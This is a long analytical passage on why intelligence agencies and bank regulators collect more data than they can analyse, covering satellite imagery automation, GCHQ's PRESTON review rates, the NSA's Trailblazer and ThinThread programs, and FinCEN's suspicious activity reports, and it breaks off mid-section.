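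SpaceX also builds satellites for the network. Reuters reported in March 2024 that the company was working under a $1.8 billion contract signed in 2021, and in April that Northrop Grumman was also involved. Small satellites may ease the problem the House committee described in 2014, because a factory that makes hundreds of them and also has civilian customers depends less on the next government order than a maker of unique parts does. But satellites in low orbits usually last only a few years, so the NRO will have to keep buying replacements. A future administration that wanted to move money to analysis would then face continuous satellite production backed by a strong company.

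The NRO has paid more attention to using the data than the planners of the Future Imagery Architecture did. Adkins told Congress that the agency was investing significantly in ground systems "to squeeze the most out of the data we collect." Troy Meink, who held the same post in 2024, acknowledged that more satellites meant more data but argued that the agency now had better tools for handling it (National Reconnaissance Office, 2024). Neither gave an amount, so outsiders cannot compare the investment with the cost of the satellites.

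The government also buys pictures from commercial companies, but the White House proposed to spend less on them. Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025) reports that a September 2025 House bill would restore the money. As in the 1990s, collection programs were competing for money with one another as well as with analysis.

Meanwhile, the administration planned to reduce staff. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the CIA would lose about 1,200 positions over several years and that other agencies, including the NSA, would lose thousands. The CIA expected to make the cuts mostly through early retirement and reduced hiring, the method that had caused trouble in the 1990s. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by more than 40 percent.

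These plans don't show how many of the lost jobs belonged to analysts. The 1,200 positions are about 6 percent of the CIA's 2013 workforce and could include case officers, technicians and administrators. The Director's office coordinates other agencies and contains some analysts but runs no satellites, so a large cut there reduces oversight and analysis but not collection. The agencies also cut staff in the 1990s, but they did so after spending fell. The 2025 plans came as the administration's request for the national program rose by about 12 percent between fiscal 2025 and 2026.

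### Who checks what the software finds

If satellite output grows tenfold in ten years, it grows by about 26 percent a year. A fixed number of analysts would have to become about 26 percent more productive every year just to examine the same share of it. No agency could hire enough analysts to keep up, so the plan depends on software.

The NGA uses software to sort pictures, and in June 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it had also begun to distribute intelligence products made without human involvement. For a simple report of what a picture shows, software therefore does both the exploitation and the dissemination, but a person, or perhaps another program, must still do the analysis.

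An invented example shows what automation can do. Suppose an agency receives a million pictures a month, of which 1,000 show something important, and its analysts can examine 100,000. If they choose at random, they find 100 of the important ones, though real analysts would choose better. The number of pictures then rises to ten million, with 10,000 important ones, while the number of analysts stays the same. The agency installs software that looks at every picture and detects 90 percent of the important ones, but also raises false alarms.

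| | Before | Software, false alarms on 2% of ordinary pictures | Software, false alarms on 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Pictures flagged by software | – | 208,800 | 98,910 |
| Pictures examined by a person | 100,000 | 100,000 | 98,910 |
| Review rate | 10% | 1% | about 1% |
| Important pictures a person sees | 100 | about 4,300 | 9,000 |

The review rate falls by nine tenths, yet the analysts see at least forty times as many important pictures. On the table's numbers, automation is a huge improvement, and it would be misleading to complain that people examine only 1 percent of the pictures collected. But the improvement depends heavily on the software's accuracy. At a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the software flags twice as many pictures as the analysts can read, and more than half of the important ones it found go unread. A 20 percent cut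 in analysts would then leave about 860 more important pictures unread each month. Getting the software to flag fewer ordinary pictures would help more than doubling the staff, which would still leave some flagged pictures unread.

Once a person confirms a picture, it goes to the analysts who combine all the sources. They used to receive 100 important pictures a month and now receive thousands. Software can group the many that show the same bombers at the same base, but the rest may still be more than the analysts can explain. Automation would then have closed the gap in exploitation but opened a wider one in analysis, making an additional analyst more valuable than before. If software became good enough to do most of the explaining too, the agency would need fewer analysts to explain pictures and more people able to tell when an explanation was wrong.

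Sending machine-written products straight to users can also shift the checking to them instead of removing it. If an analyst would have spent ten minutes verifying a report, and twenty recipients instead spend a minute each wondering whether to trust it, the NGA saves ten minutes, but the government as a whole spends ten more. Users may also skip the check because each assumes somebody else has done it. But a commander who needs to know within five minutes that a missile launcher has moved may be right to prefer an unchecked report to a verified one that arrives too late.

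The important pictures that the software misses are harder to deal with. In the example, it misses 1,000 a month, among more than 9.7 million pictures that it did not flag. An analyst who examined 10,000 of these at random would expect to find about one. To estimate the miss rate with any confidence, the agency would have to pay people to look through far more pictures than that, nearly all of them worthless. Those jobs would be among the easiest to eliminate in a year of staff cuts.

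## Intercepted communications in the United States and Britain: how much is examined

The number of satellites limits how many pictures an agency can take, but interception has no comparable limit. Once an agency has access to a cable or telephone exchange, it can copy another million messages without buying another sensor, but it still needs people who know the language and the case to understand them. In one British program that targeted known suspects, only 3 percent of intercepted communications were recorded as reviewed. Whether that is wasteful depends on what the other 97 percent contained and whether anyone could find it later.

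### The price of storing a call and of listening to it

Suppose storage costs $50 a terabyte, and an analyst costs $200,000 a year and works 1,700 hours. A ten-minute telephone call takes up about 5 megabytes, so a terabyte holds 200,000 calls and storing one costs a fortieth of a cent. The analyst costs about $118 an hour, so listening to the call once costs about $20 before any translation or write-up, which is about 80,000 times the cost of storing it. Backup copies, electricity and buildings might make storage ten times as expensive, but listening would still cost 8,000 times as much. Storage also tends to get cheaper as equipment improves, but a linguist can't listen much faster than people talk.

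Storage is cheap per message, but an agency that keeps everything eventually has to pay for large data centers. The Intercept (2019) describes a power failure in the mid-2000s that forced the NSA to move the work of its operations center to a backup site in Georgia for the first time. Hot weather and trouble at the electric company caused the failure, but the article also treats it as a sign that the agency was collecting more than its buildings could handle. The NSA later built its huge data center in Utah.

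The volume of intercepted data can make a review rate almost meaningless. In internal slides, GCHQ (2012), the British counterpart of the NSA, reported recording about 50 billion "events" a day and planning capacity for 100 billion. It typically kept them for six months. Most events were records of web visits or signs that a particular user or device was online, and only 5 percent were classed as communications. Looking at each event for one second would have taken nearly 580,000 people working around the clock, and nobody intended to do this. A low review rate is more worrying when the agency has picked its targets in advance.

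### MI5 and the PRESTON program

In 2010, MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, could not fully examine the data it collected, even though it had chosen its targets. The Intercept (2016) published secret documents from Snowden's collection, including a draft report that officials wrote in February 2010 to brief the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. The officials warned that MI5 could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might therefore miss life-saving intelligence that it already held. A second report, in March, attributed the problem to a lack of staff and tools. Except in the most important investigations, investigators received raw, unfiltered internet data, which they often did not assess fully because that took too long.

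The Treasury controls government spending, so the officials may have been preparing a request for money. But their complaint is still fairly credible. Schlesinger had argued in 1971 that agencies respond to every gap in knowledge by asking for more data, whereas these officials admitted that MI5 couldn't use the data it already had.

The 3 percent figure comes from PRESTON, a program that intercepted the calls, texts and internet data of people and organizations in Britain named on warrants signed by a minister. A unit of GCHQ helped run it. The *Preston Study*, a set of internal slides published by The Intercept in 2016, compares the number of items collected between November 1, 2008, and April 30, 2009, with the number recorded as viewed in a tracking system called Artemis. The program collected more than 5 million items in that period, so the 3 percent viewed is about 150,000, or some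 830 a day.

The figure is rough. Artemis received no viewing records from several databases, including XKeyscore, a system for searching intercepted internet data. If analysts had viewed as many items in those databases as in the ones Artemis tracked, the true rate would have been 6 percent. The collection totals covered only five of the program's sources, and a fuller count would have lowered the rate. The items collected from a suspect's internet connection also include advertisements and software updates, which nobody needs to read.

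The compilers were nevertheless concerned because all the collection was under warrant, though they did not explain why that mattered. The Intercept took them to mean that analysts could have missed crucial intelligence about known suspects. The compilers may also have been worried about the law, since it is hard to justify intruding on someone's calls if nobody listens to them.

At five minutes an item, examining everything would have taken about 490 full-time staff, compared with about 15 for the 150,000 items that people did view. MI5 would probably have gained more from using software to remove the irrelevant items first, then adding a smaller number of staff.

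The slides also contain evidence that the program worked. Most of the useful intercepts about the G20 summit in London in April 2009 came from PRESTON. Analysts could evidently find valuable material while leaving nearly all of what was collected unviewed. But the slides include no sample of the unviewed material, and without one we can't judge whether MI5 should have moved money from collection to review. The slides also list steadily rising collection at other GCHQ sites as a highlight.

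The Intercept raises the possibility that the overload contributed to MI5's failure to spot warning signs before two extremists killed a soldier, Lee Rigby, on a London street in 2013. MI5 knew both men but had missed signs including records of calls that one of them had made to a radical in Yemen linked to al-Qaeda. The article presents no evidence that the overload contributed. Investigators can also miss a telephone record because they judged the caller unimportant.

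The government did not address the figures. The Home Office, which answers for MI5, declined to comment. GCHQ declined to answer questions but said in a general statement that its work was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and under rigorous oversight. A program can meet those standards without having enough staff to use what it collects.

At the time, Parliament was considering a bill to give the agencies access to more data. Silkie Carlo of Liberty, a human rights group, asked how they could justify collecting more if they couldn't examine what they already had. Her objection is strong if the new data would add to the backlog of the same investigators. It is weaker if the data covered suspects the agencies couldn't otherwise monitor, because a hundred messages from one of them may be more useful than a million from a suspect already being monitored.

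GCHQ did seek money for better tools. By March 2011 it wanted £20.8 million for MILKWHITE, a program that let MI5, the police and the tax authority search GCHQ's stores of metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where). The money was partly for "advanced analytics" and partly for maintaining the bulk storage.

### What the NSA counted

The NSA planned to spend more on processing and analysis than on collection in 2013, so it had reason to measure what the processing achieved. A page of the 2013 budget request, which The Intercept published, shows some of the measures the agency used, including the number of voice files that software had made searchable, so that an analyst could type a word and find calls where someone had said it.

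| Fiscal year | Target | Result | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,000,000 | 255,000 | 26% |
| 2009 | 300,000 | 263,000 | 88% |
| 2010 | 500,000 | 254,000 | 51% |
| 2011 | 350,000 | 285,000 | 82% |

*Results rounded to the nearest thousand.*

The NSA missed the target every year. The apparent jump in 2009 came almost entirely from cutting the target by 70 percent, since the number of files barely changed. The agency attributed missing the 2011 target to shutting down older systems outside its headquarters to prepare for a better one.

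Searchable calls are useful, but counting them doesn't measure whether anyone understood them. Suppose the NSA makes 300,000 calls searchable in each of two years. In the first year, an analyst searches for the name of a village and finds two men planning an attack there. In the second, the software garbles the name because the speakers use an unfamiliar dialect, so the search returns nothing. The result in the budget is 300,000 in both years, as it would be if nobody had searched the files.

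A second measure was the cost of an "analytic hour equivalent", which apparently converts work done by machines into hours of analysts' time. In fiscal 2011 the NSA's target was 84 cents an hour and it achieved 23 cents, helped by growing use of machine translation. At the salary assumed above, an hour of an analyst's time costs about 500 times as much. The low cost is a gain if software does what a person would otherwise have done, such as producing a rough translation to show what a call is about. But if the translation only identifies more calls that need a linguist, it increases the demand for expensive human work.

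The NSA did worse on its measures of staff training and language skills. It wanted 60 percent of staff in one group to have completed core training in digital intelligence, but missed that target because more analysts left than expected. It then lowered the target to 55 percent for the next two years. The agency also had the desired level of capability in 28 percent of the languages it might suddenly need in a crisis, against a target of 34 percent, because its staff were too busy with current operations to attend classes. It replaced that measure with another.

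These measures at least show that the NSA had noticed the shortage of trained people. Most of the budget is still secret, and it may contain better measures of understanding. The page shows how easily the agency could come to favor work it can count. A manager can raise the number of searchable files by buying software, but has no equally simple way to raise, or even record, the number of calls that somebody understood correctly.

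Funding for better processing was uneven. Analytics Modernization, the project responsible for the searchable files, had $512.5 million in fiscal 2012, and the request for 2013 was about $420 million. Research on speech recognition, translation and other language technology received far less. According to another part of the budget, published by The Intercept, this research had eight civilian posts, and its funding was to fall from $34.0 million to $29.4 million, mainly because the request did not repeat $5 million that Congress had added the year before. The $29.4 million was little more than 1 percent of what the NSA planned to spend on collection, although it understates the total effort because other government research agencies also paid for language technology.

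### Trailblazer, an expensive attempt to fix the problem

A decade earlier, the NSA had spent heavily on trying to understand more of what it collected. Its director, Michael Hayden, launched the Trailblazer program in 1999. Trailblazer was meant to turn every intercepted signal into text or speech, search the results for patterns, store them in one database and forward the important items to the right analysts. *System error*, a Baltimore Sun investigation (Gorman, 2006), put the development cost at an estimated $1.2 billion and reported that the NSA had received only a few isolated tools. The agency cancelled the program later that year. According to Type Investigations (2013), the amount spent remained secret, so the $1.2 billion figure rests on what officials and experts told reporters.

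An expert told Gorman that the NSA discarded about 95 percent of what it gathered before converting it into readable form. A congressional inquiry found that the agency had collected more than 30 hints of the September 11 attacks over three years and that they had sat unnoticed in its databases.

More analysts could not have replaced the software. At $200,000 a year each, $1.2 billion would have paid for 1,000 more analysts for six years. The NSA was taking in about 2 million pieces of data an hour, or 48 million a day. If each new analyst had examined 100 pieces a day, they would have covered about 0.2 percent of the total.

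Gorman's sources blamed the failure mostly on management. The first plan had more than 1,000 priority items. Officials elsewhere in the agency then redefined their own projects as part of Trailblazer to protect them from cuts, and responsibility passed through three divisions, each of which changed the design. The NSA never settled on a standard format for the data. After September 11 Congress added money and Hayden pushed for speed, which left less time to correct mistakes.

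The NSA's inspector general reported in 2003 that the agency had overpaid contractors, set no limits on labor costs and failed to track all the spending. He found no evidence of specific priorities and blamed "inadequate management and oversight." Congress then barred the agency from signing large contracts without the Defense Department's permission. In April 2005, Hayden told Congress that the program was up to several hundred million dollars over budget.

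Trailblazer is good evidence that governments do not always neglect processing. Like NIMA's workstation, it also shows that spending on processing can achieve very little. But the program resembled a troubled satellite purchase more than an analysis office. The NSA gave a large contract to an outside company, promised too much, and discovered the true difficulty after spending much of the money. The budget process may therefore favor big technical projects in general, whether they collect data or process it.

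### The dispute over ThinThread

A small group inside the NSA had been working on a cheaper system, ThinThread, since before Trailblazer began. It was meant to examine records of who was communicating with whom, pick out suspicious connections, and let most other traffic pass without storing it. Hayden stopped its development three weeks before September 11, 2001. In 2002, three retired members of the group and a congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that Trailblazer was wasting money.

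The resulting audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER And THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), is heavily censored, including its cost figures. It cites a July 2001 study that described Trailblazer as poorly executed and overly expensive. The audit's central finding was that the NSA might be developing a less capable system that would "take longer and cost significantly more to develop," as quoted in a Daily Kos article by a member of the organization that represented some of the whistleblowers. Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals.

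The NSA disputed the findings. Its director replied that the world's most advanced experts in the field had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. In his memoir, quoted in Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11*, Hayden says that parts of ThinThread were elegant but that it "just wouldn't scale." He writes that a trial at a listening station in Washington State took months to prepare for a single target and produced too many false alarms. The Just Security article, by a critic of Hayden who sued for the audit's release, says the inspector general disagreed with him about scale. It also cites an analyst who used the prototype and got intelligence he could not get before.

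Both accounts could be partly right. A prototype can help one analyst with one target and still fail when thousands of people use it on every cable. The audit includes an assessment from early 2002 that found no technical obstacle to ThinThread but listed serious practical ones. The system had almost no documentation, no clearly stated goals and no way to determine whether it had succeeded. It also depended on an operator to notice and correct faults. These problems look cheaper to fix than Trailblazer's, but the NSA never tried to deploy the full system, so nobody knows what deployment would have cost. Congress gave ThinThread $3 million to develop a prototype, so that figure can't be compared with the $1.2 billion.

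The claim by ThinThread's supporters that it could have prevented the September 11 attacks is doubtful, or at least unproven. CIA staff already had crucial information about two of the hijackers and did not act on it, so more leads might not have helped.

Hayden's successor, Keith Alexander, told The Baltimore Sun that he preferred smaller steps. But like the failed first attempt, a later $500 million program called Turbulence ran into delays, cost overruns and technical problems, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

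### Storing now and searching later

The best defense of a low review rate is that analysts can return to the material later, as Clapper argued about satellite pictures. If police arrest a bomber in June, investigators will want to know whom he called in March, before they had heard of him, and they can find out only if somebody stored the records.

Suppose a call is worth $1,000 to an investigation if it turns out to matter. At the prices given at the beginning of this section, listening to it immediately costs $20, which is worthwhile only if the chance that it matters is above 1 in 50. Storing it costs a fortieth of a cent, which is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 4 million. An agency should therefore store calls that fall between those two thresholds without listening to them, so even a perfectly run agency could have a very low review rate. PRESTON offers a small example of the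 benefit of storage. Two of its sources had stopped supplying data one to two years earlier, but analysts were still finding the stored material useful.

The defense has several weaknesses, though. A search needs a starting point, such as a name or a number, so an archive is more useful for explaining an attack than for warning of one by unknown people. GCHQ also typically keeps records for no more than six months, so the record of a suspect's call in January would be gone by August. Analysts still have to read what each search returns, and there are too few of them.

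It only partly applies to PRESTON, because MI5 already knew the names. Some items would become important later, when an unknown caller turned out to be an accomplice, but much of the value of watching a known suspect comes from learning what he plans to do next.

The calculation also leaves out the harm to people whose records the government keeps. If that harm is valued at just one cent per call, storing a call is worthwhile only when the chance that it will matter is above about 1 in 100,000, which is 40 times as high as the threshold without that harm.

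After 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, a large-scale test of the argument that data should be kept in case it is needed later. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The agency held them for five years, and analysts searched them starting from numbers they suspected of links to terrorism. Almost all the records were kept only for possible later use.

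In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program's records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Much of the other information from the program duplicated what the FBI could obtain through ordinary legal orders. A majority of the board recommended ending the program.

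Two of the five members disagreed with that recommendation. One argued that a program can be worth keeping even if it has not yet stopped an attack, much as insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire. That is reasonable for rare disasters, and seven years may be too short to judge. But without some evidence that the records would help in a disaster, the same argument would justify keeping almost any archive indefinitely, and the board had looked for such evidence and found very little.

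In Britain, the Independent Bulk Powers Review, set up in May 2016 to examine the operational case for the bill's bulk powers, reached a more favorable conclusion. It found a proven case for three of the four powers, including bulk interception, and a distinct but unproven case for the fourth, the bulk hacking of equipment. The British and American findings are compatible because British bulk interception is aimed mainly at communications abroad, where the agencies have fewer alternatives, while the FBI could ask an American telephone company for a suspect's records.

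The British reviewers also concluded that the alternatives to bulk collection were often slower, more dangerous or more resource-intensive. On this view, an archive saves staff because a search can replace weeks of surveillance. That saving depends on having enough investigators to read the search results, and in 2010 MI5's own officials doubted that the agency had enough.

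## Bank reports of suspicious activity: who files them and who reads them

Civilian law enforcement has a similar archive, which private companies fill at their own expense. American banks and other businesses filed about 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2025, and the agency that receives them has fewer than 300 employees. If collection has outgrown analysis here too, the price of satellites can't be the reason, because these reports don't depend on them.

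### How a deposit becomes a report

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legal. In most countries, banks report suspected laundering to a financial intelligence unit. In the United States, this is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they suspect the customer. Launderers know the limit and split large deposits into smaller ones, so since 1996 banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports. A bank must generally file one when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime, evades the reporting rules or has no lawful purpose.

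Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days. The bank's software raises an alert, and an employee checks whether the money could have come from the restaurant's usual takings. If not, the employee files a report with a short narrative describing the deposits. The report goes into a FinCEN database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search.

A bank that fails to report suspicious activity can face a large fine. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists three civil penalties totaling more than $1.3 billion, nearly seven times the agency's appropriation for the year. But banks do not pay fines for reporting lawful transactions, as the economist Előd Takáts points out in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006).

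### What filing and reading cost

The table combines filing totals from the *Year in Review* with staff and budget figures from FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*.

| Fiscal year | Suspicious activity reports | FinCEN staff | FinCEN appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 286 | $190.2m |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 274 | $190.2m |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 271 | $190.2m |
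| 2025 | 4.8 million | 259 | $190.2m |
| 2026, enacted | – | 273 | $185.2m |
| 2027, requested | – | 314 | $210.2m |

*Staff are full-time equivalents.*

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of reports rose by about 12 percent, while FinCEN's staff fell by 9 percent. The totals vary somewhat with the counting method. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, uses FinCEN data for the calendar year and gives a total of 4.1 million reports for 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024.

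The banks' costs are less certain. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of the institute's members. To comply with anti-money-laundering rules, they employed over 14,000 people, about fifty times FinCEN's entire staff, and spent about $2.4 billion. In 2017 they reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of these reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement.

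The institute wants lighter rules, so it has a motive to show high costs and little use. FinCEN has the opposite motive, since it has to justify the burden it imposes. The institute estimates that one report takes 21.41 hours, while FinCEN estimates 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. For the 640,000 reports, that implies about 8,000 full-time employees by the institute's estimate and about 750 by FinCEN's. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different work as filing, since a bank has to investigate many alerts to find one worth reporting.

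GAO, Congress's audit office, has less at stake. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 11 banks of varied sizes each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on compliance in 2018. This was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1 percent at each of the three largest. Reporting accounted for 28 percent of the cost on average, and much of the rest went to work such as verifying customers' identities.

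Reading the reports is cheap by comparison. At ten minutes each, reading all 4.8 million once would take about 470 full-time staff. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for an analyst, they would cost $94 million, or 4 percent of what the 19 banks spent. Investigating what the reports describe would cost far more. FinCEN does only part of the reading, since the FBI, the tax authority and many others search the database themselves. There appears to be no public total for what they spend on it.

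Bank reports help isolate one possible cause of over-collection, because the banks pay for collection but the government pays for analysis. The NRO and NIMA had separate budgets, but Congress funded both and could have moved money from satellites to interpreters. It can't do that here, because a dollar that a bank saves on a needless report stays with the bank. An extra report also costs the government almost nothing to receive, so no budget official has to defend it. But the case doesn't isolate this cause completely, because banks also file reports for fear of fines. If the government fined nobody, it could receive few reports even with the banks still paying for them.

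### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Takáts set out to show that fines can push banks to behave like the boy in the fable, who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when there was a wolf.

His model has one bank and one government. The bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer looks suspicious. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how strongly the bank suspected the transfer, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

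Takáts uses symbols, but invented numbers make the steps easier to follow. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's monitoring is right 90 percent of the time. The bank then finds 108 transfers suspicious, of which 9 are laundering and 99 are lawful. The other 892 look innocent, but one of them is laundering.

If the bank reports only the 108, one in 12 reported transfers is laundering, so the government has good reason to investigate them. Suppose it uncovers the truth about half of them. In the model, the government investigates each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is laundering, so it uncovers the truth about less than 1 percent of the unreported transfers. It successfully prosecutes about 4.5 of the 10 launderers.

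The bank must also decide what to do about a transfer that looks innocent. It stays silent as long as

F ≤ c / (q × I)

where F is the fine, c is the cost of filing a report, q is the chance that an innocent-looking transfer is laundering, and I is the chance that the government finds out without a report. Here q is 1 in 892 and I is about 1 in 149, so silence leads to a fine about once in 133,000 cases. If a report costs $100, the bank gains by filing once the fine exceeds about $13.3 million. Fines can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 a transfer, the bank can't be relied on to do it unless the fine is at least about $340,000.

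| Fine for a missed report | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering | Launderers prosecuted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.6 |
| $340,000 to $13.3 million | 108 | 8.3% | 4.5 |
| Above $13.3 million | 1,000 | 1% | 0.6 |

With very high fines the bank reports everything, so the reports don't help the government choose which transfers to investigate. The fall from 4.5 to 0.6 launderers caught is partly because the government investigates less when each report is less likely to identify a launderer. But even if it spent as much as before, spread evenly over all 1,000 transfers, it would catch only about 1.6, because in the model each further increase in effort is more expensive.

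One surprising implication is that fines should be lower when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates unreported transfers harder and is more likely to catch a bank that failed to report. Takáts therefore thought that the higher fines under the Patriot Act of 2001 might have been a mistake. He also proposed charging banks a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less useful and the bank that files it does not bear that loss. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

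Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10, a fine of about $1.3 million is enough to make the bank report everything. If a report costs $1 and monitoring still costs $10, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything.

The extreme result depends on the assumption that a report contains no information except that the bank filed it. Real reports include a narrative, amounts and names, so an agency can rank them and start with the worst. I expect the loss of information to be more gradual with real reports. The model also leaves out the value of an archive, because its only use for reports is choosing whom to investigate.

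### Evidence that banks over-report

Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines rose steeply, with FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports going from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level.

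In 2005, FinCEN worried that financial institutions were coming to believe they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious." This is good evidence of the motive, since the agency had no obvious reason to disparage its own data.

The link to prosecutions is weaker. Takáts had only a few yearly figures for one country and called the evidence scattered. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed after September 11, 2001. His figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they omit drug cases that bank reports helped to solve.

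Italian data, however, show that more reports can mean more information. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point.

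### What investigators do with the reports

Investigators reply that the 4 percent figure leaves out most of their use of the reports. An agent can read one, learn where a suspect banks and pursue the case without the bank recording an inquiry about that report. GAO cites a FinCEN estimate from December 2019 that law enforcement had viewed at least 60 percent of all suspicious activity reports. Teams of federal, state and local officers review the reports filed in their districts, and the FBI searches every report electronically. The FBI also checks the database against its open cases each month and emails any matches to the agents.

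GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 used bank reports for them. At least 74 percent of users said they had no other source for the same information, or only a less efficient one. Without a report, an investigator may have to find a suspect's bank through surveillance or informants and then obtain a subpoena, which can take weeks or months. The survey is persuasive evidence that the archive saves investigators work, although they don't pay for the reports.

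According to FinCEN, 11.7 percent of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 began with a bank filing, but 88.6 percent had at least one filing on the main subject. The reports therefore mostly support cases that begin elsewhere, which fits the argument for storing reports now and searching them later. However, the higher figure does not show that the filings helped, since businesses also file more than 21 million cash reports a year and many suspects would have one anyway.

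Other figures in the *Year in Review* measure activity more than usefulness. Agencies searched the data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, but 96 percent of those searches came from federal agencies that have the data built into their own systems, and many were probably automatic. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 91 percent found the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey can show. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants to require warrants for such searches, objects that law enforcement will always value more information over less.

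Better measures would require agencies to record which reports they used and what resulted. Agencies mostly don't do this, according to a GAO finding quoted by the ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' trade publication, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback on which reports were useful. Without it, a bank has little basis for filing fewer reports.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports. The version from the credit union regulator, NCUA (2025), confirms that a bank need not document a decision not to file. This matters because if a bank had to document that decision, filing would take little extra work. In Takáts's model, such a requirement would have the same effect as lowering the cost of reporting.

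The regulators also corrected a misunderstanding. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* quotes their explanation that in October 2000 FinCEN had suggested reporting continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people had come to treat this suggestion as a requirement to review the customer again after each report. Banks therefore did years of unrequired work, as one would expect when they fear penalties for doing too little.

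In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader rule that would let banks concentrate on their greatest risks. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, reads the proposal as a signal that regulators should focus on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones. The Federal Reserve proposed matching requirements in July. If regulators follow this approach, they will be less likely to penalize a bank for a single missed report, which should reduce defensive filing. On November 17, FinCEN also proposed changes to the checks banks make on their customers, according to the FDIC (2026), another bank regulator.

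These measures aim mainly to reduce the burden on banks. It is too early to tell whether they have reduced filing, because the record total for 2025 includes less than three months after the October guidance. According to GAO's report, doubling the dollar thresholds, a blunter change, would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent. Law enforcement agencies feared losing useful information from such a change.

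There is less new money for reading the reports. FinCEN has asked for $25 million more in fiscal 2027, including money for 42 additional posts. Twenty would work on reducing the burden of the rules, ten on regulating digital assets, and four on AI and advanced analytics. Four would join a new group of analysts working on child trafficking and abuse, and four would be placed with law enforcement agencies.

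The AI posts come with $6 million, compared with $1 million for the new analysts. FinCEN also planned to introduce a tool by September 2026 that searches the reports' narratives by meaning instead of exact words. This could help investigators, who told GAO that keyword searches miss relevant reports when banks use different terms for the same crime.

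## Why organizations collect more than they use: the explanations tested on the cases

Spy hardware can't be the whole reason organizations collect more than they use, because American banks seem to over-report without satellites or defense contractors. Other explanations are divided costs, fear of criticism, the ease of counting pictures, and the political strength of the companies that build satellites. Because almost any of these sounds plausible for almost any case, the most informative cases are those where an incentive is missing or where two explanations lead to different predictions.

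The cases overrepresent failures, because commissions investigate failures much more often than offices that work well. In *Why organizations fail*, a survey of the economics of organizations, Garicano and Rayo (2015) warn that hindsight can make bad luck look like a predictable failure, and that writers may pick cases that fit their own theories. They treat their examples as "parables rather than as direct evidence of causal links." The same caution applies to Trailblazer and the Future Imagery Architecture (FIA).

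### Divided costs, blame and the look of competence

Organizations often commission reports that nobody reads and request new material before going through the old. If they gathered information only to make better choices, they would collect what was relevant and use it before asking for more. Martha Feldman and James March's *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal* (1981) starts from this puzzle, as summarized in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012). The Schlesinger Report had described much the same habit in 1971, criticizing agencies for treating every gap in knowledge as a reason to collect more data.

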